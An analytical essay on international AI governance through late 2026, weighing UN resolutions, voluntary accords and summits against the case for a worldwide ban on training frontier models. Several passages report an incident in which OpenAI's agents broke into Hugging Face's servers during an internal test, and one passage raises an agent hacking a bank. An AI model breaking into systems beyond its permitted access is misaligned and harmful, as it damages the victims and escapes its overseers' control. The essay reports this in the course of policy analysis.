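In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on selling and using AI systems that seriously threaten human rights, until governments had adequate safeguards. She also called for a ban on any use that could not comply with human rights law. Her main examples were systems that recognise faces in public places or build profiles of people. The moratorium would have taken some products off the market without stopping anyone from training models. The UN's member states never adopted it.

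The General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in March 2024. The United States drafted it, more than 120 other states backed it, and it passed without a vote, as Mishra reports in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, which resembles Bachelet's second demand. But it mostly treated AI as a means of reaching the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for reducing poverty, disease and other problems by 2030, and urged states to help developing countries share in the benefits. Opponents of a ban could quote this resolution and a Chinese one on access to AI, which the Assembly adopted a few months later with American support.

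The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 16 obliges each party to assess for itself whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI. The treaty does not cover national defence and largely excludes research on systems not yet in use, so a laboratory could train a more powerful model without breaking it.

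The Assembly has addressed military uses separately. In 2024 its disarmament committee voted 165 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, for a draft that encouraged states to address the risks of military AI, according to UN Press' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In 2025 the full Assembly adopted a text on the risks of using AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons.

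In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies to deal with AI in general. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. Neither can make rules, but in February 2026 the United States and Paraguay still voted against appointing the panel's forty members.

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined any discussion of AI before. In June, the UN's own scientific panel had warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The case for a ban rests on the possibility that AI might cause a catastrophe on its own. The next Dialogue is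 in May 2027. Tony Oweke told Stokel-Walker that the Assembly can review the powers of the two bodies only in 2027 or 2028.

### The General Assembly's opening week, September 2026

World leaders gathered in New York two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On Monday 21 September the scientific panel published its first brief, which warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to the Future of Life Institute's response, *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026).

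The same day the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal to companies and governments. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
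2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted testing.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The third request is the closest to what a ban would need, since it mentions both verification and thresholds. But under it, a model that crossed a threshold would lead states to meet, whereas the draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a training run above its threshold illegal. The signatories didn't say where the thresholds should be or what states should do at the meeting. Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding and creates no agency.

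The list of 21 September has 22 names from 20 countries, because two of the signatories are Finnish and one is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Aguirre and others give the number of countries as 22. The countries include Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia) signed, and neither did India, Brazil or Japan. The organisers left the list open for other leaders.

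On Tuesday Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his last address to the assembled leaders. He asked for slower development, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic had ten days earlier, but not for a halt. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

On Wednesday three company heads briefed the Security Council: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's agents had attacked. They called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. None of these measures would have required a resolution under Chapter VII of the Charter, as a binding ban would. According to the Russian technology site CNews, China's representative called for limits and close cooperation on safety, while the American representative opposed global management of AI and the transfer of responsibility to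 international organisations.

Oweke told Stokel-Walker that technology companies had been asking governments to band together on AI safety but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed it. The briefing partly addressed this complaint, but it took place only after a serious incident.

### A voluntary accord and an unwritten understanding

Six days later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

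The Brussels Times describes the agreement as focused mainly on self-regulation, and reports that leading figures at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted development to slow while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead at full speed. Since both groups signed, the agreement probably doesn't require much of either. It shows that the American government will endorse outside auditing as long as no foreign body is involved.

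Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". VOA reports that neither government put this in a written statement. Nobody has defined "major", and Bessent did not describe a way to check compliance. In 2024 Xi and President Biden reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons.

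Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and a ban on frontier models would almost certainly do that.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent said that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. A country can keep people in charge of its weapons and still train stronger models, so the agreement is weak evidence that either government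 would stop training them.

The talks are better evidence of how an agreement might be reached. Trump rejects international bodies but was willing to discuss limits directly with Xi, and MIRI's proposed timetable for a treaty also starts with bilateral declarations. The understanding reached in Shenzhen is at most a first step of that kind.

### What the American elections changed

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so from January 2027 they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. If Sanders and Casar reintroduce their bill to ban superintelligence, it could get hearings and perhaps a House vote, which it could not expect under the Republicans. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative who has also called for a pause and a ban, said the issue "can't wait until 2027".

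In the Senate most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, so the sponsors would need Republican support even if every Democrat agreed. Trump could then veto the bill, and his term runs until January 2029. If everyone voted, an override would take 290 representatives and 67 senators. The election alone did not produce majorities that large, but another serious incident might, since polls show considerable support for restraint among Republican voters.

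Congress has even less power to bring about a worldwide ban. American presidents negotiate treaties, and their ambassadors cast the country's votes at the UN. The Senate can refuse to approve a treaty but cannot make a president propose one. The new Congress could hold hearings, demand information from companies and attach conditions to spending. These steps would affect the American debate before 2029 much more than the US position in the Security Council.

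### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. The resulting declaration is usually called the Paris Call. Nine states and nine companies signed the version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The states included Japan, Canada and Sierra Leone, as well as France and Britain, which had not joined the September appeal. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, France's best-known developer. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

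Developers who signed promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to keep mechanisms that could shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise fills a gap, because the July break-in began in an internal test, when no customer could have reported a problem. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, whom a research ban would also need. The signatories also agreed to work on common tests and on ways to warn each other of serious incidents.

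The declaration begins with a commitment to "building advanced artificial intelligence that is safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Its signatories therefore accepted a goal that a ban would forbid. They also left each company to decide when to use its shutdown mechanism. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. Macron's office gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Google, Meta and China did not sign, nor did Bessent, who took part for the United States.

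Britain plans to put AI near the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Different methods would make it harder for governments to trust each other's findings, and creating that trust is the main purpose of verification in a treaty.

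On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. According to the UN's own report, carried by allAfrica (2026), he wanted the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not manage these alone. He said the purpose was "Not to stop innovation or spread fear." He also said that AI models must not evolve faster than people's capacity to control their safety, a principle that would limit the pace of AI development if enforced.

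Nobody had planned to adopt a treaty or binding rules in Bridgetown, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The one-year deadline may be missed because Guterres leaves office at the end of December. He said he would advise his successor to give special attention to the control of AI.

Much of the summit concerned countries that have little AI and little protection from it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said that rich countries had about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries had six. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants asked governments, businesses and foundations to set up regional pools of AI chips so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Guterres has proposed a global fund for similar purposes.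 A treaty that limited computing power could include such pools, but only if its drafters gave poorer countries a share of the permitted chips.

### A divided vote on an easier question

The most recent test of opinion in the General Assembly was a late November vote in its Second Committee, which handles economic matters and includes every member state. The committee approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and the Russian news agency TASS reports that Brazil, India and China voted in favour.

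Seventy-nine states voted for the draft and 57 against. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, citing a UN press release, while Russian reports give 42. The United States and the European Union objected to the draft. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a Russian state report, adds that the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing nations. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay decisions. Russia has its own reasons for attacking American companies, and the draft excludes military AI, on which Russia opposes binding rules.

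In 2024 the Assembly adopted the American and Chinese resolutions without a vote. Two years later, fewer than half of the UN's 193 members voted for a Russian draft that would not restrict anyone's actions. The draft received 58 percent of the votes for and against, while a call for a worldwide ban would presumably need two-thirds. Support for a ban would differ, because some states that voted for the Russian draft want more AI, and some that voted against it might favour stricter safety rules.

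### What the main parties want

**The United States** wants to keep its lead in AI. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He also calls it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that require care. Bessent told an interviewer, "We must stay ahead," and argued that frontier American laboratories are the best defence against attacks made with Chinese models. By that argument, a halt would make the country less safe, so evidence that AI is dangerous could strengthen the American case for continuing.

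**China** asks for joint control and attacks American dominance. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, suggested in September that some major powers wanted to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony. When he presented China's resolution in 2024, he called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. China's position is closer to what a treaty would need. But China has given up nothing for it so far, because American opposition prevents anyone from taking up the offer. China also stayed out of both the September appeal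 and the Paris Call, though neither would have bound it.

**The European Union** prefers to let development continue under regulation and supervision. Von der Leyen signed the September appeal, which declares that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". EU member states do not always act together. Germany and Spain signed the appeal but France did not. France led the Paris Call, and neither Germany nor Spain was among its first signatories. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before entering a market. His proposal resembles the American threat to exclude fish from countries that used driftnets, and the European market is large enough to make the proposal serious. But it would affect only companies that want to sell in Europe, and a government could still develop a model for its own use.

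**Developing countries** are not a single bloc, but their representatives repeatedly ask for access and a say in the rules. Kenya and South Africa signed the September appeal, which promised to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries". According to Xinhua, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued in Bridgetown that all countries should be able to develop and use AI as they choose, which is directly opposed to a ban on creating it. She also wanted protection from frontier laboratories. She thought that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off foreign models in an emergency, and that a laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

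### Whether any government has proposed a worldwide moratorium

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have formally proposed a worldwide moratorium on developing AI, frontier models or superintelligence. The strongest demands come from campaigners such as Aguirre, who wants every country to halt work on recursive self-improvement, and from individual legislators in the United States and Britain. Oweke points out that any UN member may introduce a resolution in the General Assembly at any time, so Kenya, Finland or Barbados could propose a moratorium without American or Chinese permission.

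The table shows how much each official text would stop.

| Text | Who accepted it | Legally binding | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly resolution, March 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | No | Use of systems that cannot comply with human rights law |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that join | Yes | Only uses that each state decides to ban |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | No | Release of models without testing |
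| White House accord, September 2026 | The American government and six companies | No | Nothing |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies at first | No | Nothing, unless a developer uses its shutdown mechanism |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | The United States and China | No, and unwritten | Major military action by AI without a person involved |
| Bridgetown call for a framework, November 2026 | The UN Secretary-General and summit participants | No | Nothing |
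| Russian draft resolution, November 2026 | 79 states in committee | No | Nothing |

Governments have accepted limits on how people use AI, and some have endorsed tests that a company must pass before releasing a model. None of these texts would forbid training a more powerful model, so a halt to frontier training would be a new kind of commitment. Governments sometimes change course quickly, as they did over atomic weapons in 1946, and ministers may say more in private than in a joint declaration. But supporters of a ban can't claim that states are already moving towards one.

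### Treaty talks and existing law

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thinks governments are using the prospect of a treaty to avoid action they could take now. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, welcomed the aim of the September appeal but said politicians had misunderstood the problem, because they were losing control of the companies, not the technology. He said a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate, and the companies can carry on in the meantime. According to cash.ch, he instead wants the European Union and the American government to enforce European law and the laws against hacking, and to hold developers liable. He expects the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible conduct.

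The talks on autonomous weapons support him on timing, since they have produced no binding rules in twelve years. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to $900 million for a company with sales of $30 billion.

The signatories of the Paris Call give the usual reply that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. This is too general to excuse a government that doesn't use its own laws. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gave Stokel-Walker a more useful version. She thinks countries should deal with AI nationally wherever they can, and the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders. Her example is a shared system for detecting and reporting AI incidents, which would save each country from building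 its own.

Existing law also has gaps. American hacking law mainly punishes people who intentionally break into computers, and the investigators of the July attack found no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to do so. The AI Act mostly covers models that companies put on the European market, while the agents in July were running in an internal test. The Act also does not apply to a Chinese laboratory that keeps its models out of Europe. American hacking law covers break-ins from abroad, but prosecutors could hardly try the people responsible while they stayed in China. Without a treaty, legislators could make developers liable for what their agents do and extend safety duties to internal use within a year or two, but they would still have little power over laboratories in other countries.

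Fines and prison sentences also come after the harm. The threat of them can make companies more careful about break-ins, fraud and data theft, and would have given OpenAI a stronger reason to monitor its tests. But no court would be left to impose them after human extinction. People who mainly fear incidents like those of 2026 should therefore agree with Spielkamp, while those who fear superintelligence need rules that apply before training starts, in every country that could do the training. Enforcing current law would be a sensible start even for that purpose, because a government that will not fine a company for breaking an existing rule is unlikely to close its laboratory under a new one.
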